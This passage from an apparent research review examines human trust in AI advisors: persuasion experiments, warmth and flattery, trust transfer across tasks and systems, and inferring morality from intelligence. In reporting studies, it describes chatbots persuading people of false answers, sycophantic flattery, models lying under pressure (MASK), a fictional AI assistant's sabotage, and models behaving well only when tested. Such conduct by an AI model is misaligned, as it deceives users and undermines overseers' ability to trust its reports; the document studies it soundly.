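The human advisors were at a disadvantage, so these results don't show that people prefer machines to people as advisors. The human advisors knew no more than the people they advised, and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One told a partner that the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity. Someone who hears a right answer defended that way has little reason to think the advisor is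 knowledgeable. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long.

Beliefs about who was giving the advice probably explain little of the gap. Nobody told participants whether their advisor was human, and about half of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. Those who mistook their human advisor for an AI were about as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly. The shopkeeper's accountant, who can explain why an answer is right, might well benefit from a good track record as much as GPT-5 did.

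In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz and paid human persuaders for winning them over. Each persuader, whether a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on about half the questions. Claude persuaded more people overall (68% versus 60%), but its influence faded over the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. The pattern resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

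### Whether the truth has an advantage

If false claims were harder to defend in conversation than true ones, people could protect themselves from a bad advisor even without feedback. This hope goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. To test it, Jones and colleagues pooled the rounds in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its record did not indicate whether it was right. The chatbot persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

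The advantage depended on how sure people initially were. It was an estimated 1 percentage point or so for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People consult chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, so they are least protected on the questions they are most likely to ask. The truth had no advantage when the chatbot gave only one-line hints, perhaps because people need to hear an argument before they can find its flaws.

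Human advisors showed a larger gap in the last round of the fourth experiment, persuading 65% of people of true answers and 33% of false ones. They persuaded the fewest people (26%) when arguing for false answers they had initially rejected and the most (74%) when arguing for true answers they had initially rejected, so disbelieving an answer didn't by itself make them unpersuasive. Chatbots also struggle to defend some false answers, though newer ones may struggle less. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up on a false answer mid-conversation, most often when it had to claim that a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10 would fill half the jar on day 5. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but by then the researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle and some others.

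Liu and colleagues found a much wider gap for Claude. People chose its answer 89% of the time when it was true and 46% when it was false. But these figures include every answer that matched Claude's, even those that people would have given anyway. Someone who already knows the answer will agree with a truthful persuader and disagree with a deceptive one without being persuaded by either.

### Flattery, warmth and agreement

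Without feedback, people may judge an advisor by how it treats them. Jones and colleagues used an AI model to tag 3,563 conversations for features such as mathematics, appeals to authority and compliments on the participant's reasoning. When a chatbot's first message contained flattery, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, controlling for how the participant opened the conversation. If 50% of people would have switched without flattery, about 71% would switch with it. No other tactic in the chatbot's first message predicted success.

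The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the models may have flattered people who already sounded persuadable. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was still highly persuasive on the same questions while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) randomly assigned a chatbot's manner. They had 407 British adults read about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. The chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but some people got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis, some got explanations built around their job or hobbies, and others got both or neither.

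Neither warmth nor tailoring raised trust. The plain version of the chatbot lowered confidence in the experts most, by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for the warm version, 4.4 for the tailored one and 8.2 for the one that combined them. Decisions barely differed between versions, with 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejecting it after talking to the chatbot. Every group talked to a chatbot, so some of these people might have changed their minds just by reconsidering.

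Warmth did have an effect in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), an experiment that gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about three of them. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more if it was warm than if it was neutral. They could look up the answers, but some checked everything and others nothing, depending mainly on prior attitudes such as how much they already trusted chatbots. People who don't check get no feedback from those answers about the advisor's accuracy.

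Agreement may affect trust more than a friendly tone does. The chatbot in the flood-barrier experiment had no information about participants' decisions, so it couldn't agree with them. In the live-chat experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to either a sycophantic model, which agreed with users and validated them, or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model reported 8% more trust in its ability (competence-based trust) and 9% more in its morals (goal-based trust).

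In an experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of an OpenAI model. The topics were stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On average, participants rated their trust in the version told to put accuracy before agreement at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. But in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version.

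People trusted the two versions instructed to be more agreeable no more than the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model was already agreeable. The instructions changed the versions' tone as well as how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Their lower trust in that version had no visible effect on how often they changed their opinions, which they did in 36% to 39% of discussions with each version.

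### When nobody can supply the correct answer

Jones and colleagues compared feedback with no feedback only among psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The adults in the fourth experiment also relied less on a chatbot after seeing its errors, but all of them got feedback. Participants earned no money for being right, and people might check an advisor's reasoning more carefully if a mistake had consequences for them.

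Five short conversations in one sitting are also a small sample of how people use chatbots. Over several months, the shopkeeper will see errors that are obvious without an official answer, such as a total smaller than one of the amounts added, and she may learn from them. She is also unlikely to use an advisor that is wrong every time. The helpful advisor that argues for one false answer is more like current chatbots, and people accepted false answers from it more readily than from an advisor with a worse record.

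The largest difference between these experiments and political advice is that all 30 questions had right answers. The researchers could choose whether to show those answers, but a contested question has no such answer to show. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback often comes late, as with career advice, or is mixed up with other causes, as when a business fails, and that on political matters it may never come. If the shopkeeper's party wins, she can follow what happens to hospital waiting times, but she won't learn what would have happened under the other party. She also can't learn from any figure whether shorter waits were worth a higher tax.

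The share of voters who would give in to a bad political advisor could differ from 48%. Many people hold firmer views about parties than about helium balloons, and in all four experiments confident people were harder to persuade. But their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On questions chosen to be hard, participants who were at least 90% sure of an answer were wrong 45% of the time.

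People who lack feedback may judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), whose participants came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. On factual questions, this method can work for people who are usually right, since a good advisor will agree with them more often than a bad one. But on a contested question, a chatbot that adjusts its opinions to each user would seem to every user to have a perfect record.

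## Experiments that move people from one task to another

After seeing three of the chatbot's formulas work, the shopkeeper has some idea of how far to trust a fourth. To learn whether those formulas also affect her trust in its reading of a lease, researchers have to give people one advisor for several jobs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave people one advisor for three jobs and asked them after every answer how accurate they expected it to be.

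### One assistant and three jobs

The researchers recruited 240 American adults, who worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: finding errors in sentences, planning one-day trips and answering everyday questions about pictures. Each participant got ten questions per task, for a total of 7,200 across the study. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks, with each task coming first, second and third equally often.

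Before starting a job, participants estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right. On each question, they either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and gave a new estimate.

People's estimates partly carried over from one job to the next. A participant who finished a job with an estimate 10 points higher than another participant's typically started the next job 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model.

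Within a job, participants' estimates moved in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies they should. The researchers first asked participants what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. The replies show how firmly someone holds a belief, because a firm belief moves less after one answer. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to work out how far each later answer should move that person's estimate.

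So people learned at half the rate that their own predictions implied. Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because such predictions are rough and random error in them makes learning look slower than it is. If people do learn this slowly, someone who brings a mistaken expectation to a new task will keep some of it for a while, even when they can see the correct answers.

### How much of the link comes from experience

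Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between jobs as rational and describe the carry-over as inertia, but that standard is too strict. Some carry-over is correct if, among the advisors a person might be dealing with, those better at one task tend to be better at others, as in the lease example. A participant who sees an assistant get seven of ten grammar questions wrong may reasonably suspect a cheap or outdated system and expect less of its travel plans. That suspicion would have been misleading in this experiment, because the assistant was scripted to do better at everything else, but participants could not have known this. To show that a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much, researchers would need to know how strongly these skills are correlated in real assistants.

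It's also unclear how much beliefs about one job caused beliefs about the next. The researchers controlled the assistant's accuracy, but not what people believed after finishing a job. Someone who is optimistic about technology will tend to give high estimates on every job, which would create a link between jobs even if experience had no effect. General attitudes mattered in this sample, where each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with starting estimates 8.4 points higher. The carry-over remained after controlling for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but that check didn't include general trust in automation.

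The paper and its appendix contain several estimates that deal with this problem in different ways. The intervals below come from the standard errors.

| What is 10 points higher | Treatment of lasting differences between people | Rise in starting belief on the next job | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the end of the previous job | Ignores them | 4.3 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Belief at the end of the previous job | Allows for them in part | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.8 |
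| Belief at the end of the previous job | Compares people only with themselves | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 |
| Assistant's actual accuracy on the previous job | Allows for them in part | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

The link between beliefs shrinks as the analysis controls more fully for lasting differences between people, and it almost disappears when people are compared only with themselves. Stable optimism would produce this pattern. But comparing people with themselves over only two changes of task also tends to understate carry-over. Someone who happens to start the second task with unusually high hopes will tend to finish it with high hopes too, then start the third nearer their usual level, which makes it look as if beliefs don't carry over.

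The estimate based on the assistant's actual accuracy is closer to a causal effect. The previous job was chosen at random, so optimists were as likely as pessimists to have just seen the assistant do well. When the assistant had been 90% accurate rather than 30%, people's starting estimates for the next job were about 5 points higher (interval roughly 3 to 8). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3 or 4 points in 10, because the 60-point gap in accuracy probably moved people's final estimates by much less than 60 points.

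Even this estimate is flawed, because the assistant's accuracy was always 30% on grammar and 90% on pictures, so the 5 points may partly reflect which job people had just done. An hour of tricky sentences might make people more pessimistic about the next task, however well the assistant did. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same first job, make the assistant good at it for half of them and bad for the rest, and then compare the two groups' expectations for a second job.

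In another analysis that included both the assistant's accuracy and people's final estimates, accuracy added almost nothing. Biswas and colleagues concluded that people's impressions, rather than the assistant's performance, shape what they expect next. However, performance affects expectations mostly by changing impressions. Because this analysis holds impressions constant, it would show little effect of accuracy even if performance mattered a great deal.

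The result is more useful for testing whether only optimism carries over between tasks. Two participants might both finish a task thinking the assistant is 70% accurate, although one saw it do well and the other saw it do badly. The one who saw it do badly is probably more optimistic by temperament. If only temperament carried over, that person should start the next task with the higher estimate, but the data show no such tendency. Experience therefore probably carries over to some extent, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

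The effect on reliance is probably small. People who thought the assistant more accurate let it answer more often, and people who were sure of themselves let it answer less. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, raising belief in the assistant's accuracy by 5 points would raise the chance of letting it answer a question from 50% to about 52%. That is much smaller than the effect of a confirmed record in the helium-balloon experiments, where the record and the next advice concerned the same kind of question.

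### Similar tasks, easier tasks and harder tasks

Researchers studied how trust carries over between tasks with robots before they studied it with chatbots. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a household robot that fetched objects and found its way around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through traffic. Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted it to do other tasks.

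The demonstrations changed trust most for tasks of the same type. After people watched the household robot attempt a task, their trust in it for another task of that type differed from their trust for the demonstrated one by only 0.3 points on average. For a task of a different type, the difference was 1.8 points. But trust also shifted a little across types, so people trusted a robot slightly less to navigate after it failed to pick up a cup.

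People who saw a machine succeed also extended their trust more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. This is sensible, since a car that can handle a busy roundabout can probably handle an empty one, but the reverse is much less certain. The sample was small and participants only stated how much they trusted the machines, though the same pattern appeared with both machines.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same process with language models and far more tasks. People estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

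For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimate. It predicted, for example, that a right answer about a television sitcom would leave expectations about arithmetic unchanged. This seems to conflict with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found between unrelated jobs, but people here saw one answer rather than ten, which is much weaker evidence. This study also measured how each person's estimate changed, so people who are optimistic about AI in general couldn't create the appearance of a link.

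When people did generalize, they sometimes went wrong because a model's skills don't group together as a person's do. For example, some people saw Llama-2, a model from 2023, solve a problem about saving and spending and became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, which it then got wrong. A more capable model can make this worse by giving people more reason to expect success elsewhere. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the imagined user needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but worst when the user needed 99%. But the differences at 99% were small, and all eight models are old. Newer models make fewer elementary mistakes, so the same generalizations might now be right more often.

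### From one system to others

The shopkeeper might also apply what she learns about her chatbot to other AI systems, such as the one her bank uses to assess loans. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied this in *One Bad Apple*, using a survey experiment with several algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The proposed explanation is that a failure lowers people's confidence that humans and AI can work well together.

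In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants to compare how much blame spreads from one algorithm to others with how much it spreads from one person to others. One study used a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same work in Kentucky was to make a mistake. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

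The gap alone doesn't show that failures spread, because every participant read about a failure. People may expect more mistakes from algorithms than from officials. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this by telling participants in later studies that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, and participants also thought algorithms were more alike than human officials were.

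A further study supports this explanation. Some participants learned that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. They gave ratings of 4.64 for another algorithm and 4.45 for another person, a difference that chance could explain. Participants who weren't told this gave ratings of 5.28 and 4.39. If people just thought badly of algorithms, learning that algorithms differ should have changed their ratings less. The gap also disappeared when a human would check the second algorithm's work, though participants may have expected the human to catch its mistakes.

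Whether it is a mistake to judge one algorithm by another depends on how they are related. Algorithms that different contractors built for two states may have little in common, but two chatbots from different companies may run on the same underlying model. In that case, one chatbot's errors are good evidence about the other's.

These judgements may have harmful practical effects. Parents read that either an algorithm or a human official had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan, and were asked about applying for such benefits in their own state, where the same kind of decision-maker would handle the application. Those in the algorithm group were less willing to apply. The application was hypothetical, and part of the reluctance may come from a dislike of dealing with an algorithm at all.

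Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, looked at bad conduct instead of bad calculations. Participants read a story about an office assistant, which was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues get the blame for the delays. In another version, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, would be to act immorally.

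In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage raised expected immorality on a seven-point scale from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Expected immorality rose from 2.51 to 3.61 for AIs but hardly changed for humans, at 4.05 after the harmless version and 4.15 after the sabotage.

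Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may be partly reasonable. Adults have met thousands of people, so one more saboteur gives them almost no new evidence about people in general, while many have little experience of AI misconduct. The difference between the experiments fits this explanation, because one person's behaviour is better evidence about a narrow group, such as office assistants, than about everyone. Even after reading about an AI saboteur, participants still expected less immorality from AIs than from humans.

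### Whether bad impressions spread further than good ones

The shopkeeper's experience with her chatbot has been good, but most research on how trust spreads between systems concerns bad experiences. Longoni and colleagues showed people failures, and Manoli and colleagues compared sabotage with routine work. Neither team tested whether an outstanding performance by one AI raises trust in others, so we can't tell from these studies whether good or bad impressions spread further.

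In the best direct comparison, by Vafa and colleagues, a prediction model put the average chance that people would revise their expectations about another question at 46% after they saw a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures describe how often people changed their minds, not how far. The difference isn't necessarily a bias, because a wrong answer is more informative to people who start with high expectations.

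The relative difficulty of the tasks may also explain some of the difference. The model of Vafa and colleagues predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's confidence on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be likelier to change it. One participant in the robot study reasoned that a robot unable to get around a stationary object couldn't follow a moving one. Failures in that study seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this reasoning, a success should spread more if the task was hard, and a failure more if it was easy. If the shopkeeper thinks spreadsheet formulas are easy for a computer, three that work should barely raise her trust in its political advice, but one that fails might lower it considerably.

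Biswas and colleagues gave people both good and bad experiences of the same assistant, but their main analysis fits one straight line to all the data, so it assumes that trust rises and falls at the same rate. Other figures in the appendix show no evidence that bad impressions last longer than good ones. People who moved to the picture questions always came from a task where the assistant had been less accurate, and their first estimate was on average about 8 points above their last one. People who moved to grammar always came from a task where it had been more accurate, and their first estimate was only about 1 point below their last one. These differences may also reflect how easy people expected each task to be for the assistant.

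### From knowing about ethics to judging right and wrong

Every task that participants did or watched in these experiments had an outcome someone could check. The sabotage story concerns an AI's morals, but it begins with obvious wrongdoing, and nobody in it gives or takes moral advice. Therefore, none of the experiments tests whether an advisor's competence on facts leads people to follow its advice on values.

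One pair of questions in the data of Vafa and colleagues comes close to testing whether trust carries over from facts to values. After seeing Llama-2 correctly answer that David Hume based morality on sympathy, people became more confident that it could say which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed a man in the heart or one who took away a son's games for skipping school. The model got this wrong. People had treated knowledge about moral philosophy as a sign of moral judgement. But the researchers picked the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often people reason this way. Almost everyone also agrees that the stabbing was wrong, so the example doesn't show whether people would trust the model on disputed questions such as taxes and abortion, where people who know equally much about Hume disagree.

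Even a small carry-over could matter more on such questions, because the shopkeeper will not be shown a correct answer about her vote, whereas participants who began the grammar task expecting too much of the assistant saw one after every sentence.

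## Experiments on whether people infer good morals from intelligence

People who expected Llama-2 to judge a stabbing correctly because it knew about Hume were reasoning from one moral subject to another. Myers and Everett studied a broader inference, from general intelligence to good morals. In nine preregistered studies, about 3,900 British adults read short descriptions of an AI or a person and rated what they expected that AI or person to be like.

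### Two ways of describing an intelligent agent

In Study 1a, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some learned that experts had tested the agent's intelligence, meaning its ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems, and found it very low or extremely high. Participants had to assume that the experts were right. The passage about the highly intelligent AI introduced the ratings with the words "Given OmegaAI's high intelligence, please answer the following questions".

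On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the unintelligent AI's morality at 2.55 and the intelligent AI's at 3.49. For Tom, the human agent, the ratings were 4.25 and 4.85. Partial eta squared was 0.11, so described intelligence accounted for 11% of the variation in morality ratings that remained after allowing for whether the agent was an AI or a person. The effect was clear but limited. The AI's perceived morality rose only about a quarter as much as its perceived intelligence, and participants still thought the highly intelligent AI less moral than the average person.

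In the other design, participants rate a single agent before and after its intelligence suddenly rises. In Study 1b, Tom takes a newly invented pill and goes from very low intelligence to "being intelligent at a super-human level". OmegaAI improves through a breakthrough in machine learning. The AI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54, and Tom's from 3.99 to 4.22. Because only the agent's intelligence changes in the story, the rise is harder to attribute to other differences that participants might imagine between a clever AI and a stupid one. But people who rate the same agent twice may guess what the researchers hope to see.

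### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A higher morality rating could reflect moral competence or moral motivation. Moral competence is knowing the norms, foreseeing who will get hurt and being able to explain why an action is wrong. Moral motivation is caring about those things enough to act on them. Myers and Everett give the example of psychopaths, some of whom understand moral norms well but feel little motivation to follow them. This matches the distinction between competence-based and goal-based trust. The shopkeeper credits a cleverer chatbot with competence if she thinks it will explain both sides of a tax dispute better, and with motivation if she thinks it will also be more concerned for people like her.

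In Studies 2a and 2b, the researchers therefore asked about the two separately. They also narrowed the definition of intelligence to the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. On that definition, a swindler who becomes more intelligent simply becomes better at swindling. Study 2b, with 362 participants, used the sudden rise in intelligence.

| Agent | Quality | Before | After | Effect size (d) |
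|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 1.52 |
| Person | Moral competence | 3.22 | 5.63 | 1.54 |
| AI | Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 1.07 |
| Person | Moral motivation | 3.94 | 4.78 | 0.56 |

Participants expected greater intelligence to improve both qualities, and expected motivation to improve more in the AI than in the person, Tom. The evidence for this difference between the AI and Tom is weaker than the evidence that people make the inference at all. The AI's motivation rating started more than a point below Tom's, so it had more room to rise, and it still finished slightly below his. Tom's pill may also have lowered his rating. Myers and Everett cite Koverola and colleagues (2022), who found that people associated superhuman intelligence produced by brain technology with immorality. In Study 2a, which compared separate groups and involved no pill, high intelligence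 raised perceived motivation about equally for the AI (d = 0.89) and the person (d = 0.88).

The three motivation questions weren't purely about motives, either. One was about how fair the agent was, including how unbiased and impartial. People may well think a clever machine is impartial without thinking it cares about anyone.

Inferring competence from intelligence is reasonable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared checklists that people and leading AI models wrote of the considerations that bear on moral cases. The models' checklists covered 83% to 89% of the considerations people listed, and contained more than twice as many distinct considerations overall. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models came closer to average human preferences,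 and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%.

Both studies measure models' answers, but a model could give good answers without any settled commitment to them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this a "facsimile problem", a term from Haas and colleagues (2026). Haas and colleagues use "moral competence" only for the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, which is a more demanding sense than Myers and Everett's.

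The evidence for inferring motivation is much weaker. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put models in situations that gave them a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact without pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly found that a large version of Llama 3.1 was more accurate than a small one (73% against 64%), but both scored about 56% for honesty. All these models are now old, and honesty about checkable facts is only one part of moral motivation. Still, the results show that models can become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest.

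### Stating the link outright

Someone could rate an AI as more moral after a breakthrough without having a view about why. In Study 3, the researchers asked 365 participants directly how the rise in intelligence had affected each quality. Participants answered on sliders from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased), with 0 meaning no change.

For the AI, the average answer was 19 for moral competence and 14 for moral motivation. For the person, the averages were 19 and 12. Participants could have left the motivation slider at zero, so many of them seem to accept the link when they have to state it. However, asking participants how a breakthrough "affected" an agent's morality may suggest to them that it had some effect.

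The same participants expected the AI to become much more trustworthy (18) but the person hardly more so (4). Those who expected motivation to improve more also expected trustworthiness to improve more. Among people who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected more competence trusted the agent slightly less. Myers and Everett suggest that these people saw an agent gaining moral knowledge without becoming more caring. That worry would be sensible, since someone who knows what hurts people can use that knowledge to hurt them. These correlations between ratings can't establish that beliefs about motives produced the trust.

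### More trust, but not reliably less danger

Participants did not consistently rate more intelligent AIs as less dangerous, as they might be expected to if they thought intelligence made an AI good. The table shows how many points higher or lower they rated a more intelligent AI than a less intelligent one on the seven-point scale. It includes four pilot studies that Myers and Everett ran first. The morality figures for Studies 2a and 2b are ratings of moral motivation.

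| Study | Less intelligent AI | More intelligent AI | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Future AI, according to sceptical experts | Future AI, according to optimistic experts | +0.63 | +0.54 | +1.03 |
| Pilot B | Fails at designing a vaccine | Succeeds | +0.93 | +1.53 | −0.32 |
| Pilot C | Comparable to ChatGPT | Becomes superintelligent | +0.24 | −0.18 | +0.83 |
| Pilot D | No better than current chatbots | Becomes a superintelligent agent | +0.44 | +0.42 | +0.89 |
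| 1a | Very low intelligence | Extremely high intelligence | +0.94 | +1.59 | +0.01 |
| 1b | Very low intelligence | The same AI after a breakthrough | +1.11 | +1.80 | +0.02 |
| 2a | Very low intelligence | Extremely high intelligence | +1.26 | +1.97 | −0.11 |
| 2b | Very low intelligence | The same AI after a breakthrough | +1.75 | +2.04 | −0.37 |

Perceived danger rose clearly in three of these studies, barely changed in three, and fell in two, though the evidence for those falls was weak. It also rose in Study 3, by 13 points on the slider. Myers and Everett think intelligence affects perceived danger in two opposing ways, since a more intelligent AI could do more harm but people also expect it to be less inclined to.

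A person can think an AI is both more trustworthy and more dangerous without contradiction. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that it behaved most closely to how the company intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs.

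The table also suggests that the starting point matters. Trust rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points relative to an AI of very low intelligence, which is unlike any chatbot the shopkeeper would use. When the AI was already comparable to ChatGPT, making it superintelligent raised its perceived morality only a little (d = 0.22) and slightly lowered trust. So the larger effects may come mainly from people expecting little good of an incompetent machine, rather than admiring a brilliant one. The main studies can't settle this because none included an AI of ordinary intelligence.

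### Other explanations for the ratings

Participants knew little about the AIs except how intelligent they were, and people in that position will use intelligence to judge morality if it seems even slightly informative. The shopkeeper has other evidence, such as the company's reputation and how the chatbot has treated her, and may give its intelligence much less weight. The AIs were also hypothetical, and nobody has experience of a machine that becomes superintelligent overnight. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction of the inference than of its strength in ordinary use. Participants' familiarity with AI made almost no difference to the results, so knowing more about AI seems to do little to prevent the inference.

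A flattering description might also improve people's overall impression of an agent, which is known as the halo effect. This could especially explain responses to the vaccine story, because the clever AI in it does something useful as well as difficult. Myers and Everett dropped such stories from their later studies. They also argue that a halo effect alone would raise ratings of unrelated qualities by similar amounts, whereas intelligence raised perceived competence more than perceived motivation. They report that becoming more moral raised an agent's perceived intelligence more than becoming more intelligent raised its perceived morality. In Study 1b, however, this was true only of Tom. For the AI, the two effects were about equal (1.0 and 1.1 points).

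The danger ratings are better evidence against a general halo effect. If people had seen the more intelligent AI as better in every way, they should also have seen it as safer, but in four of the nine studies they thought it both more moral and more dangerous. A halo effect may still have contributed to the morality ratings, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

### Capability and good conduct in current systems

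Participants may simply have noticed that more capable chatbots tend to behave better. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, developers' safety work can make capability and good behavior correlate in the systems people know.

Myers and Everett reply that this defends only part of what participants inferred. More capable models can identify and apply moral norms better, and safety training builds on that ability. But training a model on human ratings makes it behave in ways people prefer, which is not the same as making it care about their welfare. Participants also expected it to care. In the stories of a sudden rise, the change came from a breakthrough in intelligence alone, so safety work doesn't obviously explain why the AI's motives should improve. Some participants may still have assumed that any responsible developer would do that work.

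A chatbot that always acted as if it cared about the shopkeeper's interests would serve her as well as one that did care. But a chatbot can behave well in developers' tests and badly elsewhere, like the advisor that gives slanted advice only where nobody checks.

Newer models do not always behave better. In tests reported in June 2026, Anthropic found its Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty between models largely to design decisions and later training, rather than to capability alone.

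Myers and Everett worry that if voters and politicians think smarter AI is automatically safer, they may stop demanding the safety work that currently makes that belief roughly true.

### From ratings to following advice

Participants in the nine studies received no advice, so their ratings measure trust, not reliance. Trust and reliance can differ, as they did in the donation experiment. Believing that an AI has good motives might affect whether someone consults it but have little effect on how much its advice influences them. It might also lead them to check the advice less carefully, which trustworthiness ratings wouldn't show.

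The questions were also about qualities that almost everyone approves of, such as avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Supporters of rival parties can all want a fair tax system but disagree about which taxes are fair. So the shopkeeper could think her chatbot is kind and impartial but still reject its view of which party she should vote for.

To test whether an AI's intelligence makes people follow its moral advice, researchers would have to show them the AI doing well or badly at technical tasks, then have it advise them on a moral question and measure how much their answers changed. Myers and Everett propose a step in this direction, replacing the written descriptions with real demonstrations of intelligence. If people did follow the advice more closely after a good performance, researchers would still have to find out whether the performance had improved people's opinion of the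 AI's motives or only of its grasp of the facts.

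## Experiments on moral advice from AI

People may expect a cleverer AI to have better morals and still not want moral advice from it. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies in which 2,604 people in the UK judged advisors by what they recommended in a dilemma. In one dilemma, a man hiding in a basement with his baby and five other people must decide whether to smother the crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the others.

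In the two largest studies, participants read identical advice from an advisor described as either a human expert or an AI. Those told it was an AI trusted the advisor less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

How much participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust better than whether it came from an AI or a human. But participants who agreed with an AI adviser were less confident that they would agree with their adviser on another moral problem than those who agreed with a human. Myers and Everett suggest that people are more likely to see good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI. If so, trust in an AI carries over slowly even from one moral question to another, which is a much shorter step than from technical tasks to political questions.

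Participants also expected an AI to be utilitarian, that is, to recommend whatever does the most good overall, even killing one person to save several. In the last study, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisors on such a case. When asked which was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one that always favoured the killing. The most trusted advisor was the one that always opposed it. Some of the distrust therefore seems to concern an AI's values rather than its ability, so showing that it is good at factual tasks, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, would do little to remove that distrust.

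These results are all ratings. In the two largest studies, participants gave their own view of each dilemma only before reading the advice, and in the other two only afterwards. The studies therefore can't show whether advice from a distrusted AI changes people's minds.

### The same moral advice under two names

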